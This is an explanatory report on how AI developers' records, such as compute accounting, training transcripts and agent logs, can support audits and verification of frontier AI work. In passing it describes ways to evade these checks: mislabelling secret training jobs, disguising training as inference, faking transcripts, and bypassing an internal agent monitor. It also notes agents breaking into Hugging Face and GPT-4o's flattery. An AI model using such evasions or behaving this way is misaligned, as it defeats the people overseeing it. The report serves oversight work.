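# Company records as a source for monitoring frontier AI development

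## What records an AI developer leaves and who could read them

AI developers keep many records of their work. Training software writes logs, engineers save each version of their code, data centre systems record the hours that chips run, and staff write test reports, minutes and messages. Auditors, regulators and courts have long used such records to check on banks, airlines and food producers, but the practice is new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, most outside assessors of the most capable AI systems had the same access as ordinary users.

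A record is anything stored that shows what a company or its systems did, such as a log, a file, a message or a saved model. Forensic researchers call it an artefact. An audit trail is a set of records in time order from which an independent reader can reconstruct an event or a decision. One log file is rarely enough. Someone who wants to know why a company released a certain model on a certain day needs the test results, the approval, the approver's name and the model version approved, as well as some way to connect them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) therefore calls for data and decisions to be available, accessible and traceable.

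*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets a stricter standard for the language models behind today's chatbots. Its audit trail is time-stamped, covers every stage of a model's life, and includes approvals and waivers alongside the technical data. Authorised readers can search the trail, which is also tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected.

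A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability; Brundage and colleagues include models up to one year behind the best. Staff first collect data from the web, from sellers and from the company's own products, then filter and label it. In training, software running on thousands of chips adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers measure this computing power, or compute, in chip-hours or in operations (FLOP), and they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Staff then test checkpoints for dangerous abilities, usually under a safety framework, the company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. A release gate is a check that the model must pass, with someone's approval, before the company releases it or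 uses it more widely. In internal deployment, a developer uses its models for its own research and code, often before release. Many of these models work as agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line or a browser. Each agent run can leave a transcript of the instructions, the tool calls, the results and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts.

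### What each stage leaves behind

Researchers in digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers, have catalogued these traces. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Forensic AI Life Cycle with seven stages, which should help investigators know where to look when a crime involves an AI system. A condensed version follows.

| Stage | Records | Who holds them | Question they help to settle |
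|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and quality assurance | Policies, design documents, risk assessments | The developer, usually for internal use only | Who was accountable for a failure? |
| | Test procedures, test results, audit results | The developer | When did an abnormal behaviour first appear? |
| | Backups and version history | The developer | What state was the system in on a given day? |
| | Monitoring and user-tracking data | The developer, and firms that collected or bought the data | How did the system and its users behave after release? |
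| Data acquisition | Raw data, access logs, purchase negotiations, payments | The developer, the data seller, the operator of the storage server | Where did the data come from, and how did the company get it? |
| Data preparation | Prepared and half-prepared data, processing pipelines | The developer, and contractors who label data | How did the data change before training? |
| Model development | Checkpoints, training settings and metrics, model code | The developer | Did someone tamper with training, and what can the model do? |
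| | Hardware contracts, payments, chip-usage logs | The developer, and the owner of any rented chips | Did the company train this model itself or steal it? |
| Model integration (building the model into a product) | Source code, prompt templates, input and output filters | The maker of the product | What could the model reach, and what stood in its way? |
| Deployment | Packaged software, configurations, hosting agreements | Both the sender and the recipient of the software | Did someone swap the model on the way out? |
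| Use | Inputs, outputs, chain of thought, tool calls, log files | The user's device, the provider's server, or both | What did the system do, and at whose request? |
| | Usage and billing logs | The company that hosts the model | Are there signs of misuse? |

The entry in the third column determines which legal process can reach a record. If a developer rents its chips, buys its data or sends labelling work to contractors, those firms hold part of the evidence, perhaps in another country. This sometimes helps people trying to read the records, because user data that a developer has deleted may survive at a company that bought it, and a host's billing logs may be the only evidence left when the model is inaccessible.

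To build the list, Staeves and colleagues started from 20 existing life-cycle models that an earlier review had identified as the most important. Those models are meant to organise industrial work or keep it ethical, and none suits an investigation. The researchers noted which steps all the models shared and which appeared in only some, then read the technical literature on each step for records that it mentioned or took for granted. For example, few papers state that training produces a trained model. The researchers stopped once at least three further relevant publications had added nothing to the list. Finally, they regrouped the steps so that each stage produces its own types of record. They describe the result as a conceptual synthesis and do not claim it is a systematic review.

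FALC draws no arrows between its stages, unlike most life-cycle models, which run from data to training to release. Real projects don't always follow that order. A team may change data during training, buy data already prepared, or skip a stage. Staeves and colleagues decided against drawing the typical connections because an investigator who placed a crime at an early stage might then not search the later ones. Someone investigating poisoned training data, for instance, would want test results from months later, which can show when the model first behaved oddly. The governance and quality assurance stage runs throughout the other six.

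Staeves and colleagues tested FALC on one real case, the US National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry into the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The public file has 44 items and mentions 30 AI-related records, all of which fit FALC's categories. Of these, 26 belong to governance and quality assurance (such as policies on driver fatigue, phones and seat belts) and four to use. None came from data collection or training, so the case is a weak test of FALC for a company whose main business is training models. On the governance side, FALC lacks entries for board minutes, release approvals and everyday staff messages, all of which appear in a longer list by Brundage and colleagues. It also leaves out records from the end of a system's life, such as deletion logs and certificates of destruction, because Staeves and colleagues treat destroyed evidence as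 a separate subject.

For a reader of company records, the most useful advice from Staeves and colleagues is to start with the ordinary documents and often to treat the model itself as a last resort. They paired each type of record with the questions it might help to settle, and judged whether investigators already have a method for using it to answer them. Investigators have methods for policies, audit results and version histories, but mostly lack them for the model, since no established forensic technique can infer from a model's behaviour whether its makers gave it a property on purpose or the property emerged by accident.

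### Four types of information

FALC sorts records by where they arise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts information roughly by how close it is to what people actually did, which is also useful to know. The paper's purpose was narrower than a criminal investigator's: to work out how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by May 2025.

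Structural information describes how the company intends to govern itself. It includes organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by management and public reports. A company can share these records easily and at little risk, but a reviewer who has only these records cannot tell whether anyone acts on them.

Procedural information, such as process manuals, internal reports, approval emails and request tickets, shows how the company turns its intentions into routines. A reviewer can use these records to establish that a control exists and to trace a particular event through it, but they don't show the unwritten habits around the control.

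Operational information reveals those habits. A reviewer gets it by watching people work or asking them about their work. It includes interviews, meetings, message threads and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish. Only some of it is on record, because people don't always write interviews down.

Technical information comes from the models and the machines they run on, and includes test results, system logs, monitoring dashboards and model weights. Reviewers can use it to compare safety claims with data from the system itself, but this requires specialist skill and a lot of computing power.

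More detailed records tend to be more confidential. Homewood and colleagues rate organisation charts low in confidentiality, board minutes medium, and operational messages, system logs and test results high. An exception is access to a model through an API, the interface through which outside software sends it requests, which they rate public even though it counts as technical information. This probably helps explain why outside scrutiny has consisted largely of testing models.

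### What a test of the finished model leaves open

The dates on release checklists and decision logs show whether a company ran its safety tests before approving a release. Suppose two companies own identical models. One ran its safety tests, found nothing alarming and then approved the release. The other approved the release and ran the tests a week later. Questioning the models would not reveal which company followed its release gate, because both models give the same answers.

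Testing is even less able to detect an undisclosed training run, because testers can only test models they are given. The relevant evidence comes from compute accounting, which tracks what all of a company's chips were doing so that a large block of unexplained use stands out. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by assurance level, which is how much confidence an audit supports given its access and methods. They expect a few weeks of testing through an API to catch dangerous abilities that surface under standard tests, as well as glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. To confirm that the company followed its release gate, they would have auditors spend months with decision records and staff. To rule out a major hidden training run, auditors would need detailed logs of all the company's computing over years, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought an audit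 of that depth would be very difficult at best.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from March 2026 in which a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and anyone could remove the label by changing a single setting. It also missed calls from agents to helper agents. Someone testing the model through a public interface could not have found either fault.

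Testing remains useful even when a developer's records are available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, distinguishes two kinds of assessment. Confirmatory assessments examine how a developer carried out its own assessment and whether the conclusions hold, while robustness assessments test the same safety claims by different methods. Confirmatory assessments depend on the developer's records, which contain no tests for dangers that nobody at the company thought to look for.

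Brundage and colleagues give the name abstraction error to the general mistake of taking a part for the whole. An audit can be right about the thing it covered and wrong about the company. They describe four ways for this to happen:

- **Portfolio blindness.** A developer runs many models at once, among them customer variants, research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor finds the flagship well controlled and misses a riskier system next to it.
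- **Configuration drift.** Someone relaxes a filter, rewrites the standing instructions or connects a new tool, and the same model behaves differently from the one the auditor tested.
- **Unsafe assembly of safe parts.** A model refuses harmful requests in a chat window but contributes to harm inside an agent that chains many tool calls together over a long task.
- **Boundary mismatch.** The public interface is well guarded and the training systems are not. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without its safeguards.

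Each has some counterpart in the records: an inventory of models, a change history, transcripts of whole agent runs, a log of who opened the weights. Brundage and colleagues argue that such errors are not rare, but they base this on how developers work, not on a count of audits that went wrong. Several of them also work for organisations that carry out or promote audits. Their argument is still sound within its limits, and it applies equally to people who read records, because even a perfect log of one team's agents does not cover other teams.

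### Who sees what

Most people within a company see little of this material. According to Homewood and colleagues, the staff who carry out the safety framework see more of it than nearly everyone else, including senior management, the board and employees on other projects.

| Reader | Normally sees | Normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Test results, monitoring systems, transcripts, what colleagues know but never wrote down | A view of projects outside their own remit |
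| Internal audit (the unit that checks the company's controls and reports to the board) | Policies, controls and the staff who run them | Independence from the company |
| Board | Its own minutes, and reports that management or a reviewer prepares | The logs and messages behind the reports |
| Outside auditor | The public model, sometimes an early version, and whatever documents the contract allows | Live internal systems and most internal records |
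| Regulator | Incident reports, filings and compliance certificates that the law demands | Day-to-day records, unless it has the power to demand them |
| Court | What the parties submit or a judge orders them to disclose | Whatever nobody kept or asked for |
| Public | System cards (developers' reports on a model's properties and risks), blog posts, research papers | Nearly everything else, often including how the developer ran its tests |

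The outside auditor's position changed most in 2026. After METR's work at Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days on site at OpenAI. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues say such evaluators could read records of deployment decisions, test transcripts, logs of internal agents, incident reports and board minutes. They propose escalating serious or unresolved findings to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to government if that fails.

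If a company shares board minutes or incident reports with an evaluator, a court may then be able to compel their disclosure. Charnock and colleagues expect this risk to make some companies reluctant to share them.

### Records for oversight and records for work

Some records exist so that people can check on the company. These oversight records include system cards, audit reports, signed approvals and the automatic event logs that the EU's AI Act requires of systems it classes as high-risk. Far more are working records, which people create to do their jobs. Engineers keep a code history so they can undo mistakes, teams use chip scheduler logs to help them share machines, and employees send messages to get answers from colleagues.

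An oversight record is the easier kind to stage, because whoever writes it knows who will read it and what it ought to show, and can choose the tests and wording to suit. Ojewale and colleagues describe model cards, an older form of system card, as curated and static, because staff often compile them by hand from internal notes and each card summarises a model as it stood at one release. An honest oversight record can also be inadequate. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the AI Act's duty to keep logs is separate from its duty to make human oversight possible. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can formally satisfy the logging duty and still fail to support oversight if its entries do not make clear what kind of event each one describes and how the events relate.

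Working records are harder to fake because there are many of them and they have to be consistent. A secret training run would leave traces in chip-usage logs, data transfers, payments, code histories and the messages of the people who ran it, most of them written before anyone knew an auditor would ask for them. This advantage shrinks once staff expect outsiders to read what they write. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may then censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record.

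Working records are also less complete, since people write down only what the job needs. Engineers' tools for tracking experiments store settings, datasets, code versions and scores in detail. But as Ojewale and colleagues observe, they often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why. Engineers don't need that information to make a training run work. Other records are scattered across different systems. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To find out what happened, the bank has to piece together the model version, the prompt template and the approval from experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. Sometimes the recording itself fails. About 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform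 for sharing AI models.

One remedy is to have the tools that developers work with produce oversight records during use. Ojewale and colleagues have written open-source software that stores approvals and waivers in the same append-only log as technical events, though so far they offer it as a proof of concept. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build this kind of logging into agents, including records of the plans that an agent considered and rejected.

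Such a log may still be incomplete. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an unlogged action leaves no gap in the chain of entries, so an intact chain is not evidence that every action was logged. It would be evidence only if every action with outside effects had to pass through a control point that writes the entry before letting the action proceed.

Where no such control point exists, a reader can still compare the two kinds of record. Brundage and colleagues' list of what auditors might request includes a reconciliation of the computing a company declares with the computing recorded in its logs. A mismatch may be a sign of deception, or the company may only have lost track of how its chips are being used.

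## Records of training: data, code and computing power

Comparing the computing power a developer declared with the amount logged is the most direct way to check whether it has trained a model it has not disclosed. This comparison is only as reliable as the records used. A training run leaves many kinds of records, from data purchase contracts to electricity meter readings, but each kind covers only one part of the run.

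| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, access logs, purchase contracts | Where data came from and when it arrived | Whether the company trained a model on it |
| Filtering logs and processing pipelines | Which rules staff applied and how much they removed | What the rules missed |
| Code version history | Who changed the code, and how it stood at each step | Which version ran |
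| Configuration files | The planned size of the model, amount of data and settings | Whether the run followed the plan |
| Loss curves (the model's error over time) | When training progressed, stalled or restarted | Which model and data produced the curve |
| Checkpoints | What the model could do at that point | How the company arrived at those weights |
| Cluster-scheduler logs (the software that assigns chips to jobs) | Which job held which chips, and for how long | What the job computed |
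| Cloud bills | How much chip time the company rented | What it did with that time, and with its own chips |
| Power readings | Whether the chips were busy | What they were busy with |

### Where the data and code came from

Provenance is the documented origin and handling of data, code or a model. For data, provenance records begin with payments, contracts and the access logs on the server that supplied the files. Later records come from the processing pipeline, the series of small programs that clean, filter and label the data. Staeves and colleagues point out that teams sometimes save half-prepared versions, which let a reader compare the dataset before and after a given step. They also note that some pipelines alter data during training, so the stored dataset is not exactly the data the model was trained on, and the reader also needs the pipeline's code.

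Suppose a developer states that it removed papers on dangerous viruses from its training data. The filtering log may show the rule it used and the number of documents it deleted. An auditor with both the raw and the filtered data can rerun the filter and search the remaining documents for papers it missed. But these checks don't rule out that the model was trained on the same papers in a later, smaller run. To rule that out, the auditor needs a list of every job that changed the model's weights and some reason to believe the list is complete.

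*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways to test a claim about where data came from. A developer could point to the data's position in a large public dataset, have the supplier confirm the sale or, for synthetic data, produce the program that generated it. An auditor could also check whether the data has the statistical properties of ordinary text or code. These tests can fail if the supplier colludes with the developer or if someone has planted material in the public dataset.

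Code history alone may not show which code a training run used, or when that code was written. In Git, the version-control software that most developers use, the date on a change comes from the author's own computer, and people with the right permissions can rewrite the history. An engineer can also start a run with changes that aren't in the shared history. The code history is much stronger evidence when the scheduler's log or the run's configuration file contains the identifier of the exact version that ran.

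The base model and checkpoints show what each round of training changed. Staeves and colleagues add that some companies mark their models by training them to memorise an artificial, abnormal piece of data. If a suspect model reproduces that data, that is evidence of where the model came from, but not of every change made to it since.

Checkpoints are the most useful of these files because a reader can run and test them. Their large size also gives a company more reason to delete them than any of the other files, but storage cost is a weak excuse. For a model with a trillion weights, each checkpoint, with the extra numbers needed to resume training, might take up 14 terabytes. A thousand of them would fill 7,000 two-terabyte drives. At $90 a drive, the price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, the drives would cost $630,000, while the training run itself could cost well over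 $100 million.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is an attempt to make the list of jobs complete. It treats computing power as a balance, usually in chip-hours:

residual = installed capacity − logged jobs − downtime

Installed capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. If the logged jobs account for nearly all of it, there was not enough computing left over for a large run outside the logs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this to prove that it had not carried out a training run above some size. The developer would show that none of its jobs contributed to such a run, and that the jobs together add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

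Baker and colleagues explain why it makes sense to count chips rather than other ingredients of AI. Datasets and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up almost no space. Electricity is hard to hide but has countless other uses. High-end AI chips are bulky in the quantities that matter, and few people buy thousands of them for anything other than AI.

A hypothetical company owns 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and its jobs achieve 40% of that peak on average (the utilisation).

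- Capacity over 30 days: 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours.
- Work done in one chip-hour: 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.
- A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that some laws use as a threshold: about 69 million chip-hours.
- Capacity over a year: 876 million chip-hours, of which the run takes about 8%.

A run of that size should show up in other records too. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of text), so the configuration file might list a trillion weights and 16.7 trillion tokens. If the company rented the chips at $2 an hour each, the bill would be about $139 million. If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run would use about 104 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

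If the year's balance leaves a residual of 3%, 26 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. That is enough for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than a third of the 10^26 run, or about 38 separate runs of 10^24 FLOP each. Three years of such residuals would be enough for the full run. The same percentage can conceal more computation in a larger fleet. With about 264,000 of these chips, a 3% residual in a single year would be enough for the entire run.

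An auditor should ask for monthly or even daily balances, because a short hidden job is harder to detect in a yearly one. If the company used its whole 3% at once, on all its chips, the job would last 11 days. A yearly balance would still show a residual of 3%, but a monthly one would show 36% in the month when the job ran. If the company instead used 3,000 chips at all times, the 10^26 run would take more than two and a half years, and the model would probably be out of date by the time it was finished.

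### Errors in the sum

Few honest companies would get a residual of zero, because chips break, wait for data or sit reserved for jobs that have not started. Someone could log working chips as broken, so an auditor would want repair tickets and power readings to back up the downtime figure.

A bigger source of error is utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software, so a chip-hour can represent very different amounts of work. Counting operations instead creates a different problem, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a company that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of repeated work. A dishonest company could falsely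 claim such repetition and use the extra operations for something else.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways a verifier could account for a company's use of computing power without trusting the company's logs. All three use sensors outside the chips, such as electricity meters on the power supply to each server.

One method counts the hours in which chips were active, then credits each verified job with only the hours it would have needed if the company had run it efficiently:

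hours credited = operations in the job ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

It is hard to decide what utilisation a verifier should assume. In the example above, the company used 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. A verifier who assumes 50% will calculate that it needed only 56 million and find 14 million unexplained, although the company did nothing wrong. If the verifier assumes 40% but the company actually reached 50%, the company could hide 14 million chip-hours of other training. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the figure close to the best achievable in practice and giving companies technical help to reach it.

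Another method estimates total operations from the chips' power draw, and limits how much repeated calculation a company may claim. The verifier multiplies power by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy, and adds up the results over time. Operations per unit of energy vary with the type of job, the cooling and the wear on the chip. The weather also has an effect. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

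The remaining method compares the detailed pattern of power use and network traffic with the pattern the declared job should produce. Only this method of the three bears directly on what a job was, but Baker and colleagues warn that a company might learn to imitate the pattern in fewer chip-hours.

A false label can defeat a simple comparison of total computing hours with the hours logged for each job. If staff enter a secret training run in the scheduler as "customer traffic" or "batch evaluation", no hours are left unexplained. The comparison tests whether the list of jobs is complete, but not whether each job is described correctly. Labels can also be wrong without any bad intent, since engineers tend to reuse old job names and project codes. Wrong labels are an equal problem for anyone who uses them to measure how a company divides its computing between activities.

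### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have done a similar calculation for decades. They start with the plutonium or uranium at a plant at the beginning of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and subtract what they measure at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The 3% residual presents the same problem, because in a large enough operation an acceptable error is bigger than the amount inspectors are trying to detect.

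Inspectors therefore never rely on the sum alone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the IAEA's numbered seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, as a model for inspecting AI hardware. Baker and colleagues, who adapted their framework from one the IAEA uses, note that the agency has often learned of violations from national governments rather than through its own work.

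Accounting for compute differs from accounting for plutonium in several ways, most of which make it harder. Inspectors who doubt a plutonium figure can weigh the material again months later. A chip-hour can't be measured again once it has passed, so a verifier who doubts last March's figures has only last March's records. Diverting plutonium also reduces the stock, whereas chips that ran a forbidden job are still in their racks afterwards. Finally, inspectors can identify plutonium by measuring it, whatever the label on the container. Scher and Thiergart observe that training and other AI work are hard to tell apart at the level of the chip, because both consist of basic arithmetic.

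The threshold is also less stable. The amount of plutonium a bomb requires depends on physics and changes little, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. A residual that was harmless one year may be a concern two years later.

Compute has two advantages over nuclear material for verification. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them exactly, which nobody can do with plutonium dissolved in acid. A verifier can also repeat a computation.

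### Re-running parts of a training run

To find out whether a job was what its label claims, a verifier can do part of it again and see whether the result matches. Baker and colleagues trace the idea to Jia and colleagues, who in 2021 described proof-of-learning, a way for a company to show that it did the computation behind a model. Choi and colleagues followed in 2023 with proof-of-training-data, which is meant to establish what data went into the model as well. In outline, a test would go like this:

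1. During training, the company saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It also keeps everything needed to get from each one to the next: the code, the settings, the data in the order used and the seeds of the random-number generators. Scher and Thiergart call this a training transcript.
2. The company commits itself to the transcript before it learns which parts the verifier will test, for instance by handing over a digital fingerprint of the files.
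3. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. On computers that both sides trust, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair and runs the declared code on the declared data.
5. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the later checkpoint. Small differences are normal. A large one means that the transcript doesn't describe what happened.
6. The verifier applies cheaper tests to all the checkpoints, including those outside the sample.

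Random sampling reduces the computing power needed for verification. If the transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 60, checking the 10^26 FLOP run would take about 4.2 million chip-hours, or 5,800 chips for a month. That is a lot for an auditor, though only 6% of the original run. The verifier would have about a 95% chance of sampling at least one false segment if 50 were false, but only a 6% chance if one were.

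A company might join the first part of one training run's records to the last part of another's. Every segment would then pass verification except the one at the join, which a random sample would probably miss. But the weights would change abruptly there, and a test for sudden jumps takes so little computation that the verifier can apply it to every segment. Another test checks whether a checkpoint does unusually well on the latest data in the transcript, as it should because models tend to perform best on data from recent training. If it doesn't, the company may have trained it on something else. The verifier can also check whether the model's scores improved along the smooth curve typical of large training runs.

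Matching checkpoints are not enough, because a company might construct a transcript that reproduces correctly but describes a run that never took place. Choi and colleagues therefore require that a valid transcript be infeasible to produce except by doing the training. All the known attacks are attempts to get around this requirement. Some use specially made data, a carefully chosen order of data or a manipulated starting point. Others use code that looks like a training program but merely copies in weights that the company computed earlier.

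Requiring the company to start from random weights, and to use its data in a random order that the verifier can check, blocks many of these attacks. Baker and colleagues consider this a powerful defence, but it doesn't suit every kind of training. In some reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, the model generates its training data as it goes, so the company can't shuffle the data beforehand. For attacks through the code, Baker and colleagues propose checking that the program has the structure of ordinary training, with separate parts for running the model, measuring its error and updating its weights, so that each part can do only its own job.

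Exact repetition is also difficult for technical reasons. Computers round off numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and many AI chips run faster when they don't keep to a fixed order. Developers can avoid this variation. According to Baker and colleagues, Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure. If they don't, the verifier has to accept small differences between runs and show that a developer could not hide cheating within them.

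Partial re-running is still at the research stage. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated its feasibility as medium and expected it to need one to five years of development. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that the defences rest on rules of thumb, have had only limited testing, and may still be open to new attacks. They list detecting data and code designed to fool the test as an open problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that governments or companies could put in place within about a year, and re-running is not among them. This is only weak evidence that re-running is not ready, because the paper is about export control.

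An auditor inside a willing company has an easier task than these papers assume, because they mostly imagine rival states, such as the United States and China, each prepared to spend billions of dollars on cheating and unwilling to let the other see its code. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can substitute for technology, so little new research is needed if an inspector may read the code running on the chips. An auditor with that access could watch engineers restart a run from an old checkpoint. This would be weaker than a test on independent machines, but it would expose a careless fabrication and show whether the company had kept enough records to repeat its own work.

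### Inspections, chip logs and power meters

Wasil and colleagues examine ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre. On-site inspectors would check chip identifiers against the declared inventory and read the chips' activity logs to see whether their use stayed within the declared purposes and limits. They would also examine training transcripts, and at the developer's offices they could review code and interview staff. Wasil and colleagues suggest that site visits could probably detect forbidden training only if chips kept suitable activity logs, which would require agreement on hardware rules. They also list hiding equipment and doctoring the logs as countermeasures.

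Inspectors who count chips can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle AI servers to China. According to their account, the scheme involved setting out non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Such replicas would make the installed computing capacity look right while the real chips were used elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs and to examine the stickers for tampering.

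For rented chips, they propose an audit that adds up the computing power each customer received, using the cloud provider's allocation logs, bills and usage figures. They rate the audit's effectiveness as medium and the access it requires as relatively invasive, and they class it as novel, meaning that export-control authorities do not yet use it. A customer could divide its work among several providers to stay below a limit, so providers would need to share information, much as banks do to detect fraud. The audit would also help someone check a developer's own accounts, because the developer does not control the provider's logs.

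Wasil and colleagues think a reasonably accurate measurement of the electricity reaching a data centre could be used to estimate the approximate number of operations performed there. They call the method plausible but unproven, and expect coarse readings to reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart add that a state could disguise training by running it about 20% less efficiently, so that its chip use resembled that of a finished model answering queries. They see more promise in letting an inspector read the code once while recording the power and network patterns of approved jobs. If later readings departed from those patterns, the code would be inspected again.

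Their feasibility estimates for the methods most relevant to company records are as follows. The times refer to research and development.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking chips against an inventory | High | Under 1 year |
| Keeping a registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Power and network patterns, with temporary access to code | High | Under 2 years |
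| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Classifying jobs by how heavily they use the chips | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart describe these ratings, which date from 2024, as rough. Methods that must establish whether the records are true are rated lower, which shows that keeping records is easier than verifying them.

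Because each method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend using several that fail in different ways. They describe six layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that determined states could get around the first three, which are technical, until research has made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, and they address false labels directly, since someone has to write the label and others have to work on the job it describes. The GPT-4 and Gemini papers list 287 and 1,254 contributors respectively. Baker and colleagues caution that a company could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and that automation may reduce the number it needs.

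### What outsiders can estimate

Outsiders can still estimate a company's installed computing capacity. Commercial satellite images have a resolution finer than one metre, enough to follow construction and pick out cooling units. Planning documents and environmental permits may give a building's floor area, power supply or number of backup generators, and suppliers sometimes announce large orders.

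Power is usually the most helpful figure. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a 150-megawatt supply can run 100,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts it can run only 75,000, so the estimate depends heavily on which chips the site uses. The estimate is also an upper limit, since a company may build the power supply long before it fills the racks.

Scher and Thiergart rate satellite images as highly feasible for spotting construction, but doubt that they can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and say that other industrial buildings may look similar too. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared images because chips give off heat that is hard to mask, though a state could put a data centre underground or pump the heat into a lake. A commercial developer would find it much harder to hide the heat this way because it needs permits, builders and a grid connection. It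 could more easily rent chips in another firm's building, shared with other customers, where a photograph cannot show which customer is using which chips.

An outside estimate of a company's computing power is most useful to an auditor who also has the company's inventory. If a finished building with a live grid connection is missing from the inventory, the auditor can ask about it. The building's heat does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because both uses produce heat.

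## Logs of AI systems in use, inside the company and by customers

When a model answers a customer or works for one of the developer's own engineers, the software around it can log the request, the response and every step in between. These logs are the most direct evidence of how an AI system behaves outside a test. There are too many for people to read, so developers have other AI models read them and pass suspicious cases to staff. Logs of internal agents matter most for safety, because those agents can change the company's own code and computers. Customer logs help detect misuse but also contain a lot of private information.

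### What an agent transcript contains

An ordinary chatbot log is a list of questions and answers. An agent's transcript is longer, because the agent may take hundreds of steps after a single instruction. The transcript includes the user's request and the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies the records an investigator would need after an AI agent causes harm. Its approach comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back to supervision and company practice. For agents, the paper looks for causes in how the developer built the system, the circumstances of the task, and the agent's mistakes, such as overlooking a warning or misunderstanding a request.

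| Record | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Whether the developer's own instructions caused the behaviour |
| User's request | Whether the task was unclear or harmful |
| Web pages, emails and files the agent read | Whether someone had planted instructions in them |
| Chain of thought, actions and responses | At which step the run went wrong |
| Logs from filters and other software around the model | Whether a safeguard failed |
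| State of each tool before and after | What the agent changed |
| Model version, settings and random seed | Whether an investigator can repeat the run |
| Change log for the model and its software | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |

Investigators cannot explain some incidents from conversation logs alone. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt. A log of only questions and answers would have contained the strange replies but not that change. A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. Investigators would need a log of those changes, as well as the chats, to examine that explanation.

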